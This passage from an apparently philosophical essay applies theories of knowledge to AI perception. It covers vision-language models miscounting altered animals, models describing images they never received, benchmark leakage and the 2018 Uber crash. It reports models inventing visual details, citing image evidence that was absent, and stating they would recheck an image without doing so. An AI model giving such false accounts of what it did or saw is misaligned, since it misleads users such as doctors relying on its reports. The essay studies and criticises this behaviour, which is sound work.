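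Alzahrani and colleagues tried to make models use such information. When a language model produces its next word, it weighs the parts of its input by "attention". Part *j* gets a share proportional to exp(*z*ⱼ), where *z*ⱼ is a score the network computes. Adding ln α to a part's score therefore multiplies its weight by α before the shares are adjusted to add up to one. If the legs had 10% of the attention and α is 3, their share becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. The team examined two models and found that the relevant parts of the picture received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in one model and 19.6% in the other. But boosting attention to those parts in 14 open models raised accuracy by only 3.3 points on average, even with the best of 12 settings picked for each model, so too little attention is at most a small part of the explanation for the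 errors.

Image detail may matter more in some cases. The base model in *BaseRSI* normally received the wolf as 84 image pieces, 36 of them on the legs, and saw a normal animal. When it received 2,124 pieces, it listed the legs one by one and answered "five" in all five runs. But Vo and colleagues found that tripling image width raised accuracy by less than three points across their whole set.

### A true belief that is insensitive

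Suppose a model sees an ordinary dog and correctly believes that it has four legs. A picture of the same dog altered to have a different number of legs directly tests whether that belief is sensitive, because the alteration makes the belief false and changes almost nothing else. The test is cleaner than in the case of X-ray markers, where one has to find or construct a film of the same patient in a different state of health.

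Sensitivity depends on how often the model repeats the usual number for altered pictures, which is slightly different from its accuracy. A model that answers "six" to a picture of a five-legged dog is wrong, but it has given up the belief that the dog has four legs, as sensitivity requires. In the 2025 tests, about 94% of answers about altered animals repeated the usual number, so nearly all the true beliefs about normal animals were probably insensitive. In the matched pairs in *CounterCount*, the models were right about 91.6% of unaltered pictures and gave the usual number for 39.1% of altered ones, so they must have done both for between 30.7% and 39.1% of pairs. If the altered picture shows how the belief would most easily have been false, then between 34% and 43% of the models' true beliefs about unaltered pictures were insensitive.

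For a real dog, the closest situation in which the belief that it has four legs is false is usually one where it has three, because dogs that have lost a leg are fairly common and dogs with five hardly exist. In *CounterCount*, models wrongly gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with something removed, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with something added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook. A model may also treat the missing leg as hidden, which is often right in ordinary photographs.

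Reliability gives a very different verdict. Let *q* be the share of altered pictures among those a model receives. With the scores from 2025,

reliability = (1 − *q*) × 1.00 + *q* × 0.17

The result depends almost entirely on *q*. For comparison, the last column describes a program that recognizes the subject and always gives the usual number:

| Share of altered pictures | All altered subjects (17% right) | Five-legged mammals (2.5% right) | Usual number every time |
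|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 58.5% | 51.3% | 50.0% |

When one picture in 100 is altered, a model that never checks the legs is as reliable as anyone could reasonably ask. Raising its accuracy on altered pictures from 17% to 50% would add only a third of a percentage point to its overall accuracy, which a developer testing it on ordinary photographs would barely notice.

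The belief about the ordinary dog can also be safe. The dog could not easily have had a different number of legs, just as the car clamped in its parking bay could not easily have been gone. But in a veterinary surgery that performs amputations, the next dog could easily have three legs, so a model that would still answer "four" has an unsafe belief even about a dog with all its legs. The extreme case is a model that receives pictures drawn at random from the *CounterCount* collection, where half are altered. It is in much the same position as Henry among the papier-mâché barns.

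### Whether looking and remembering are two methods

Nozick made sensitivity relative to a method so that a grandmother who looks at her grandson can know that he is well, even though her family would have deceived her if he had been ill. Someone could defend the vision-language model in the same way. Perhaps it looks at the picture and counts the legs when the dog is ordinary, and answers from its prior only when the picture is strange. Its belief about the ordinary dog would then be sensitive relative to looking, regardless of how it answers about five-legged dogs.

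The defence fails as it stands because the model's switch of method would differ from the grandmother's. Her family would have changed her method because they knew that the boy was ill. A model that counted the legs of normal dogs and used its prior only for abnormal ones would first have to detect that a dog was abnormal, and then ignore what it had detected. It is simpler to suppose that the model uses its prior for both.

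A better defence is that the model both looks and remembers, and that its belief about the ordinary dog rests on both because they agree. In *Philosophical Explanations* Nozick considers a father who believes on faith that his son is innocent of a crime, and then sees a conclusive demonstration of it in court. Belief based on the demonstration tracks the truth, but belief based on faith doesn't, because he would have kept his faith even if his son were guilty. Nozick holds that the father knows only if the demonstration outweighs his faith, which depends on what he would believe if the two conflicted. An altered picture creates such a conflict, and for animals in the 2025 tests the models gave the remembered answer about 94% of the time. By Nozick's rule, the models didn't know that the ordinary animals had four legs, even if part of their processing had counted correctly.

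All this assumes that we can tell when two answers come from the same method. Nozick held that methods are the same if they are the same "from the inside", so a believer who would have the same experience is using the same method. Someone deceived by a perfect illusion therefore still counts as using her eyes. This principle is hard to apply to a model that may have no experience. If we require the model's exact input to stay the same instead, the test becomes impossible to pass. A network with fixed weights would give the same answer to the same picture even if the real dog had five legs, so it could never know anything by looking. One method must therefore cover different pictures, and Nozick's principle doesn't determine how different they may be.

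The model's written reasoning could mean either that it remembered how many legs the animal has or that it looked. For the three-legged rhea, the base model in *BaseRSI* wrote that "the animal is a bird (rhea), which has two legs", which is plainly remembering. But it also described the two legs, one straight and one at an angle, as if it had looked for them.

Some models have two counting methods that an observer can tell apart. Molmo-72B, an open model, can mark the position of each thing it counts before it answers. Vo and colleagues found that it counted correctly for 48.90% of altered animals overall, but for 90.11% of those whose legs it marked. Moondream, a far smaller model that they set to mark every item, scored 74.36%. The pictures on which Molmo marked legs may have been easier, but the difference is large. When Molmo marks four legs on an ordinary dog, its belief is probably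 sensitive, even if it would have answered without marking on another occasion. As in the grandmother's case, it seems right to ask only about the method actually used.

A critic of relative sensitivity can still object that the verdict depends on an unjustified choice of method. If the method is "answering a question about a picture", Molmo's belief may be insensitive, because it often answers without marking the legs. If the method is "marking each leg", the belief is probably sensitive. Accounts of reliability face the same problem in choosing process types. Dropping the reference to methods would avoid the problem, but it would also imply that the grandmother doesn't know her grandson is well while he stands in front of her, which is unacceptable. It would be better to admit that sensitivity gives a clear verdict only where there is independent evidence about the method, such as Molmo's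 marks, and that the verdict may be indeterminate for a model that answers in a single word.

### Knowing without checking

The harder objection is that knowledge may not require sensitivity at all. A woman hears a dog barking behind a fence and believes that it has four legs. If the dog had lost a leg, it would have sounded the same and she would still have believed this. Her belief is as insensitive as the model's, but many people would say that she knows, since nearly all dogs have four legs and she has no reason to think this one is an exception. Similarly, the man who drops his rubbish down the chute knows where it is going. If these are cases of knowledge, a model that recognizes a dog and remembers how many legs dogs have may also know that this one has four.

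But she doesn't see that it has four legs, and neither does the model if it relies only on its prior. The altered pictures are better evidence of what a belief is based on than of whether it is knowledge. They show that the number of legs in the picture has little influence on the answer, so whatever the model knows about that number, it mostly doesn't know by perception. Sensitivity may be a reasonable requirement for perceptual knowledge even if it is too strict for knowledge drawn from experience of similar cases.

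Saul Kripke raised a different problem for tracking accounts by changing the story about barns. In his version, nobody in the district can build a red façade, and Henry sees a real red barn. His belief that there is a red barn is sensitive, because no façade could have produced it, but his belief that there is a barn is insensitive, because a white façade might have stood there instead. On Nozick's account, Henry may therefore know that there is a red barn without knowing that there is a barn.

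The miscounting models produce the same oddity. Suppose one of them sees an ordinary photograph of a dog and believes both "the picture shows a four-legged dog" and "the animal in the picture has four legs". The first belief would most easily be false if the picture showed something else, such as a parrot, and the model would notice that, so the belief is sensitive. The second would be false only if the animal had a different number of legs. If the nearest such possibility is a dog that has lost one, the model may well still answer "four", which makes the second belief insensitive. Nozick would then credit the model with knowing that the picture shows a four-legged dog but not that the animal has four legs. He had already accepted that one can fail to know what follows from one's knowledge, but he applied this to remote possibilities such as brains in vats, and it is much less attractive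 when applied to an ordinary photograph.

### Expectations in human perception

Human perception relies on priors too. Most people who look into the hollow side of a mask see a face that bulges outwards, even when they know it is hollow. Vo and colleagues found the same tendency in counting. They showed 78 people pictures of normal and altered animals for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. With 0.2 seconds, people counted correctly for half of the altered animals, and about a third of their answers were the usual number. With 2 seconds, they counted correctly for 93.75%. If reliance on a prior rules out perceptual knowledge, people who glimpse a dog often don't know by sight how many legs it has.

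A prior also improves perception in ordinary conditions. A dog photographed from the side often has one leg hidden behind another. A system that counted only visible legs would answer "three", while one with a sensible prior would answer "four". The prior helps with adherence, because the system keeps believing the truth when the view gets worse, but it can also make that belief insensitive.

Probability theory even recommends answering "four" in some cases where the evidence favours five. Suppose the best evidence a model has is as good as the probe, which was right about 95% of the time, and that it errs equally often in both directions. A reading of "five legs" is then about 20 times likelier from a five-legged animal than from a four-legged one. If one picture in 1,000 shows an extra leg,

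odds of five legs = 20 × (1 ÷ 999) ≈ 1 to 50

The right conclusion from this evidence is that the animal almost certainly has four legs and the reading is wrong. A person with the same evidence should conclude the same, but a clear view of five separate legs should be much stronger evidence.

If this defence is right, a model should change its answer once it is told that altered pictures are common. With the same evidence, "five" becomes the better answer when more than about one picture in 21 is altered. Alzahrani and colleagues warned their models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, but accuracy rose by only 4.3 points, to 53.8%. Vo and colleagues gave two models more help by showing them labelled examples of a normal and a five-legged animal and telling them that the next one had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from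 9.52% to 60.81%, which is roughly what the defence implies. The same help made o4-mini give the usual number far less often, in 13.04% of answers instead of 97.25%, but it still usually miscounted the legs, with accuracy rising only from 0.18% to 8.30%.

Training can also weaken the prior. Alam took two small models that had got every altered animal wrong and trained them to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. They then answered correctly for 22% to 35% of altered animals. They improved less, and less consistently, on altered logos, flags and boards, so what they learned was at least partly specific to legs.

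A user who can see the picture will notice the fifth leg and reject the model's answer of "four". A blind woman who asks her phone whether her dog still has all its legs after an accident can't check the answer this way. If the model would answer "four" whether or not the dog had lost a leg, her belief is as insensitive as the model's even when the answer is true. The answer also adds nothing to what she already knew about dogs, which she can no longer rely on after the accident.

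## Vision-language models that describe images they never received

When asked about an image that nobody sent, vision-language models may describe it without expressing doubt or mentioning that it is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call this the mirage effect in *Mirage*. These answers can't be based on an image, which raises the question of how many answers are based on the image when models do receive one.

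To measure the effect, the team wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them as plain text to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of a model's replies did neither. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

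The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times per kind. It named a range of conditions, more often diseases than normal findings, even though the prompt was the same each time and only the random choices among likely next words differed. The miscounting models gave the same answer nearly every time, which was a reason to call it a belief, but many mirages are too unstable to be called beliefs.

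### Benchmark scores without images

Models can also be right about images they never received. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six widely used benchmarks, once with the images or video frames and once without, and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

Averages ranged from 70% to 80% across models and from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. The team also trained a text-only model with 3 billion weights, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On new questions from the benchmark, it beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average.

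The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models* that such a result means "something is deeply wrong", but the fault is mainly in the test. The small model had practised on questions from the same source, so its success shows that their wording and answer options reveal a lot about the correct answers. It doesn't show that a model given an image ignores it.

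The mirage scores should also be discounted somewhat. The prompts told the models that they had an image and, for five of the six benchmarks, that they must choose exactly one answer, so a model might have answered even if it had detected that the image was missing. The ratio also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, and a model that got 80% of them right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of about 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 63%.

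But lucky guessing is not the whole explanation. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks used for this comparison when the prompt admitted that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model behaving as if it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess. They tested only one model and one wording of the guessing prompt, which also asked for a reason, so the wording may explain part of the drop. If they are right, asking a model to guess, which is the usual way to find questions that don't need an image, misses many of them.

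### The B-Clean remedy

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure, B-Clean, for comparing models on an existing benchmark. Each model first answers all the questions without images. The testers remove every question that at least one model got right, then run all the models with images on the rest. (They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and discard whatever it gets right.) For three models, the results were:

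| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 72.8% | 68.0% → 68.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 65.9% → 39.1% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 68.8% → 23.2% | 63.5% → 22.1% |

B-Clean removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck as well as questions whose wording gives away the answer. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would answer correctly on 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark whose wording revealed nothing. It also keeps questions whose wording misleads the models. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would get every remaining question wrong, whereas random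 choice among five options would get 20% right. This may partly explain why all three models scored close to 20% on MicroVQA after cleaning. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

### Newer models, and why training allows mirages

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) repeated the medical test with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Vohra falsely told the models that one image was attached, gave the patient's age, sex and race, and asked for a diagnosis on a form with fixed fields. Gemini nearly always declined. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, and Claude did so for six. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", but declined every time when "lesion" replaced "mole".

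In 62 of those 94 replies, Claude acknowledged in its explanation that the image was missing but still named a disease in the diagnosis field. If belief requires some coherence among a system's states, it is hard to say what Claude believed in those cases.

*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (November 2026) found no mirages when a uniform grey picture replaced the medical image in 183 cases. None of the nine models tested, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, reported the disease in question, and all of them asked for a better image. Unlike the earlier prompts, this one explicitly offered that option, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

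Standard training does little to prevent mirages, according to Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the right answer, and let *H* be entropy, as before. The best possible model that ignores the image has an average training error, or loss, only slightly higher than that of the best one that uses it:

difference in loss = H(*A* | *Q*) − H(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

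If an image completely settles a yes-or-no question, it adds 1 bit of information when the wording reveals nothing about the answer, but an average of only 0.47 bits when the wording already makes one answer 90% likely. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so training does not determine what a model does when an image is missing.

Ahmed and colleagues tested this on a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using blank or unrelated pictures. Further training on ordinary examples raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%. When they added examples in which the image was blank or wrong and the right response was to decline, the rate fell to 6.1%. But the model then failed to answer 22.2% of questions that came with the right image, up from 1.6%.

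These rates are probably too high. When people checked a sample, they agreed with only about 60% of the automated judge's verdicts of "mirage". They agreed with 48% of the verdicts from a second judge, which used Asadi and colleagues' instructions. That judge also counted accurate descriptions of a wrong image as mirages, a mistake it could not have made on Phantom-0, which had no images.

### What a belief rests on

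In epistemology, the basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. A reason in this sense is more than a cause. *Epistemic Reasons II* contrasts a man who expects to meet an old friend because a fortune cookie said so with a woman whose brain lesion makes beliefs pop into her head. The fortune cookie's message is the man's reason for his belief, though a bad one. The lesion causes the woman's beliefs but isn't her reason for holding them.

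Causal accounts hold that a belief is based on a reason if the reason causes it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* uses a case from Alvin Plantinga to show why the phrase "in the right way" is needed. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, drops his tea in surprise, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it is not his evidence for it.

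An image can also affect a model in a way that has nothing to do with what the image shows. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) studied a model that writes questions about figures in scientific papers. Before special training, even the wrong figure from the same paper made the right questions more probable than no figure did, so the model was responding to the mere presence of a figure. After the training, a wrong figure made the right questions less probable than no figure did, as one would expect if the model had come to rely on what the figure showed.

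Other accounts depend on what would have happened without the reason. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the believer is disposed to revise the belief or give it up on losing that reason. Anyone who takes a high mirage score to show that a model doesn't rely on images seems to assume, similarly, that an answer never rested on the image if it stays the same without it.

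This assumption can fail when an answer is overdetermined, meaning that the image and the question are each enough to produce it. A model may use the image even though it could get the same answer from the question alone. Similarly, a leg in the middle of a table may carry weight even though the table would stand on its four corner legs without it.

Marshall Swain's account allows for such cases by also counting reserve reasons, which didn't cause the belief but would have if the actual causes had been absent. Swain was responding to Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent because of a card reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated proof, but only his faith in the cards is strong enough to overcome his wish to see the case closed. Lehrer thinks the proof gives him knowledge, and on Swain's account his belief rests on the proof. Goldman disagrees,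 because only the lawyer's faith in the cards determines what he believes. Swain's account also has an awkward result for models. If a model reads an answer off the image but would otherwise have got it from the wording, its answer rests partly on the wording, even if the wording contributed nothing this time.

Kevin McCain instead proposes, roughly, that a belief rests on a group of reasons if each directly causes it and the group would sustain it without any other causes. The middle leg passes this test because it would hold the table up without the corner legs. For a model, the test is whether the image would produce the answer if the wording gave no clues.

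### Ninety right with images, seventy without

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 70 without, for a mirage score of 0.78. If it is right both times about *x* questions, it is right about 90 − *x* only with the image and 70 − *x* only without it, and wrong both times about *x* − 60. None of these numbers can be negative, so *x* is between 60 and 70:

| | If *x* = 60 | If *x* = 70 |
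|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 60 | 70 |
| Right only with the image | 30 | 20 |
| Right only without the image | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong both times | 0 | 10 |

So between 20 and 30 of the correct answers needed an image. The model would have got the rest right anyway, but because of overdetermination it may have used the image for some or all of those too. A score of 0.78 is compatible with the model having used images for all 90 correct answers or for as few as 20. Checking which questions it got right both with and without images doesn't help, since those are the ones in doubt.

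Consider one question, "Which lung has fluid around it?", about a film that shows fluid on the left. Four imaginary models each add a number for the wording to a number for the film, and answer "left" if the total is above zero and "right" if it is below. The last column shows what happens if someone swaps in a film with fluid on the right:

| Model | Wording | Film | Original film | No film | Swapped film |
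|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5, "left" | 0, no answer | −5, "right" |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5, "left" | 2, "left" | −1, "right" |
| C | 3 | 2 | 5, "left" | 3, "left" | 1, "left" |
| D | 5 | 0 | 5, "left" | 5, "left" | 5, "left" |

With the original film, all four models answer "left". When the film is removed, only A stops giving that answer. The swap also separates B from C and D, because B's answer follows the film when the film and wording conflict. C and D give the same answers in all three cases, although the film contributes to C's answer and not to D's. The difference appears only in their totals, which fall from 5 to 1 for C and stay at 5 for D. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tests real models in a similar way, by blanking out the part of a picture that a question concerns and measuring how much the model's confidence changes.

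On McCain's account, B's and C's original answers are both based on the film, because the film would have been enough without the wording. But only B's answer is sensitive, since C would have answered "left" even if the fluid had been on the right. By Nozick's rule about conflicting methods, C therefore doesn't know where the fluid is. So an answer can be based on an image without being knowledge gained by looking.

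### Removing only what the question is about

A swapped film changes much more than the side the fluid is on, particularly if it comes from another patient. The November test made a smaller change. For 219 medical images, its team used software to fill in the lesion so that it disappeared. Since a model might react to signs of editing, they also made a control version of each image, in which the software filled in an equally large region elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then calculated

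gap = share of erased images on which the model no longer reports the lesion − share of control images on which it doesn't report it

The gap is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer or reacts only to editing, and 1 for a model whose answers depend entirely on the lesion. The nine commercial models scored between 0.27 and 0.47. They correctly reported the lesion in 83% to 89% of the images that contained one, but still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images from which the software had erased it.

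Some of these reports may have been correct, because erasing doesn't always work. Two specialists checked 36 of the erased images and thought that 16 still showed the disease. On the 20 they judged clear, a small sample, the models still reported the disease 43% of the time. The same models never reported a disease from a grey picture, so their answers did rest on something in the images. In many cases this can't have been the lesion, but it may have been the surrounding tissue or an instrument in view. Asking whether an answer rests on "the image" is too coarse when the image contains both the lesion and things that usually accompany it.

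### Knowing without looking

Some answers that models give without an image may still be knowledge. Someone who asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray has presumably seen the fracture on the film or read about it in a report. A reader of the question can infer that the patient has a fracture, probably of a rib. This belief may even be sensitive, meaning that the reader would not hold it if it were false, because the questioner would have asked something else if the bones had been intact. The reader learns of the fracture from the questioner, as we do when someone tells us what she has seen.

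So a belief can be sensitive to what an image shows without being perceptual. A perceptual belief must come from sensory input, and here the model had only a sentence. If it knows about the fracture, it knows through inference or testimony. The difference matters when the sentence is wrong, because a model that examines the X-ray could find that nothing is broken, while one that relies on the sentence will repeat the error.

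The text-only model that beat the radiologists is harder to assess. It uses patterns in the wording of the questions, like a student who has noticed how an examiner phrases correct options. This method is reliable within the benchmark, so a reliabilist who counts only those questions may credit the model with knowledge about the patients' lungs. But the patterns come from how the benchmark's makers wrote the questions, and they are a shortcut, like a hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray. A doctor who asks about a new patient doesn't have the answer yet, so the model can't pick it up from her wording in the same way, although it may pick up what she suspects.

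Background statistics are another possible source, as when the woman who hears a dog behind a fence believes it has four legs. Claude's diagnosis of melanoma has much weaker support. Vohra notes that melanoma is more common in older white men, and that the experiment can't distinguish a sound estimate of how common it is from a bias in the training text. But most moles are harmless, even in older white men. A sound estimate might justify considering melanoma somewhat more likely, but not naming it in 94 out of 100 replies, so Claude would not have known that such a patient had melanoma even if he had it.

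### Reasons that cite details that were never there

A model that infers an answer from the wording of a question could include that in its reply, but the replies that Asadi and colleagues collected cite visual evidence instead. Gemini 3 Pro described a bright area in the left half of a brain on a scan that didn't exist, and concluded that the patient had had a stroke. If such a conclusion happened to be true, whether it could be knowledge would depend on what the invented details contributed to it.

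A language model chooses each word partly on the basis of the words it has already written, so the diagnosis of a stroke may have come from the sentence about the bright area. The diagnosis would then rest on a false premise, like Nozick's conclusion that someone in his office owns a Ford, and it would not be knowledge even if the patient had had a stroke. Or the answer may have come from the wording of the question, and the description may have played no part in it. The answer could then be inferred knowledge with a false account of its source. Jonathan Schaffer imagines a demon that does this to people. It leaves their beliefs true and their reasons good, but makes the beliefs rest on something other than those reasons, and the victims may not notice.

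Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that both things happen in models, even when the image is present. They call an answer mirage-like if the model also gives it, in similar words, without the image. Simple probes of the model's internal numbers could distinguish such answers from others with 57% to 81% accuracy on closely matched questions. The probes did best on the benchmark whose wording helped least, and the team hypothesizes that models construct a false picture internally there. The mirage-like label would also cover the answers of models B and C above, even though those answers did rest on the film.

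Some philosophers hold that a belief rests on whatever the believer takes to be a good reason for it. On that view, one might say that the stroke diagnosis rests on the bright area because the model cites it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty for this view, in which a cult leader persuades a follower that the follower's belief in God is a good reason for all his other beliefs. It hardly follows that those beliefs now rest on it. Similarly, a model can cite an image out of habit. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), a model received a question about spots near a kidney with an unrelated picture. Its answer began "Based on the image provided" and described calcium deposits.

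*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar claim, made by models while reasoning, that they will check the image again. The researchers let 15 open models work through a problem, then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" and simultaneously replaced the image with a similar one that had a different answer. The reasoning version of the largest model answered 88.8% of the new images correctly when it started from scratch, but only 34.1% after the switch. When the user asked it to look again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The model could therefore see the difference, but its statement that it was checking the image was no evidence that it had checked.

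Models still use an image after they start to reason. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) cut off models' access to the image at different stages of their internal processing. When the models answered directly, losing access after they had processed the question did little harm. When they reasoned step by step, losing access while they wrote made their answers less accurate. But in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, the text that the model had already written mattered more than the image.

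Invented details can also mislead a user whose initial judgment is sound. Suppose a doctor thinks from a patient's history that there is a 10% chance of a certain disease. She then asks a model to read the scan, and it reports signs that are nine times as likely with the disease as without it. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, so she now thinks the chance is 50%. If the model never received the scan and worked from the same history, she has counted that history twice and should have stayed at 10%. A note that the scan was missing would have warned her. Most of Claude's melanoma replies included such a note in the explanation, but a hospital program that collected only the diagnosis field would have dropped it.

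## A self-driving car that kept reclassifying a pedestrian

Unlike models that describe missing images, the self-driving test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 had sensory input. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian, and until the last second and a half it predicted that she would stay out of its path. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

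The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. At 9:58 p.m. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

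### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software combined their readings and labelled each object a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", meaning unknown. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system gave each object a likely goal based on its label, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, its "tracking history", to predict a path. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using that history. It gave "other" objects no goal, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the way.

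| Seconds before impact | Label | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | first detection | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | none | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | dropped | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | in use | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other by turns | dropped at each change | still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
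| 2.6 | bicycle | dropped | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | in use | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | dropped | still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | dropped | in the car's lane, fully in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, because it required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits allowed. The software then held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator, so that the system could check the hazard and the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After that second, the permitted braking could not prevent the crash, so the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.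 The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

The limit on braking was 7 metres per second squared. At that rate a car needs a distance of

*v*² ÷ (2 × 7)

to stop from speed *v*. At 1.2 seconds the car was doing about 19 metres per second, so it needed about 27 metres and had about 22. At 2.6 seconds it had about 50, which was enough. Late braking might still have saved her, though. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Braking 1.4 seconds before impact avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations, because the slower car gave her time to get past. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

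### Learned labels and written rules

The *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the labels but not how Uber built the classifier that assigned them. Such classifiers are normally learned, and Uber's probably was. Engineers seem to have written the other steps as rules, which gave each object a goal based on its label unless the label was "other", discarded the object's history when its label changed, and delayed braking by one second. Training the classifier better would not have changed these rules. The label "vehicle" represented Herzberg as moving along the left lane only in combination with the rules, so any belief about her path belonged to the whole driving system.

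It is less clear why the classifier never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that didn't consider jaywalkers, and IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. But the NTSB also writes that the system could predict the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, so the label must have been available there. The design clearly didn't assign such pedestrians the goal of crossing the road.

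### Knowing that something is there

Throughout the 5.6 seconds the system represented an object where Herzberg was. How often it was right depends on the proposition:

| Proposition | Time for which the system represented it, out of 5.6 seconds |
|---|---|
| Something is there | 5.6 |
| A bicycle is there | at least 2.3 |
| It will be fully in the car's way | 1.2 |
| A pedestrian is there | 0 |

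The belief that something was there was plausibly knowledge. It was true, and it was sensitive, since an empty road would not have reflected the laser pulses in the same way. It was also adherent, because it survived every change of label. None of this carries over to beliefs about what the object was. A reliabilist therefore has to score the two separately, counting every detection of a real object as a success for the first and only correct labels as successes for the second. (The range of roads and lighting conditions to include is a further choice, as it was for the image classifier.)

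The label changes also show how fragile a correct label could have been. In about a second, the system switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" while Herzberg kept walking. If one of those switches had produced "pedestrian" for a tenth of a second, the label would have been true, but it would have disappeared with the next reading even though she was still a pedestrian. Nozick would deny that the system knew she was a pedestrian, because its belief would not have been adherent.

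For those 2.3 seconds, the label made the system expect movement along the lane, which is how people ride bicycles but not how they push them across a road. If the content of a state depends on how the rest of the system uses it, the label meant something like "someone is cycling here" and was false, though one might say the system was right because there really was a bicycle.

The label "other" seems more cautious because it holds back a belief about what the object is, and Goldman asked that a mechanism at least hold back false beliefs. But under the next rule, the system predicted that an object with this label would stay where it was. At 5.2 seconds the lidar's single detection gave no velocity, and the system continued as if the velocity were zero. It could have braked in time without knowing that Herzberg was a person, if it had known that something was moving into its lane.

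### Following an object and tracking the truth

Engineers say that a system tracks an object when it links successive detections to that object. Nozick's "tracking" concerns what a believer would believe if the facts were different. A system can do either without the other. If Uber's software had kept an unbroken record of Herzberg's positions but labelled her a vehicle throughout, it would have tracked her in the engineers' sense while being wrong about what she was. A parking camera that judges each frame separately can track whether a bay is occupied, in Nozick's sense, without linking its detections of any car.

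The two are connected when the belief is about movement. Two positions, *x*₁ at time *t*₁ and *x*₂ at time *t*₂, give an average velocity:

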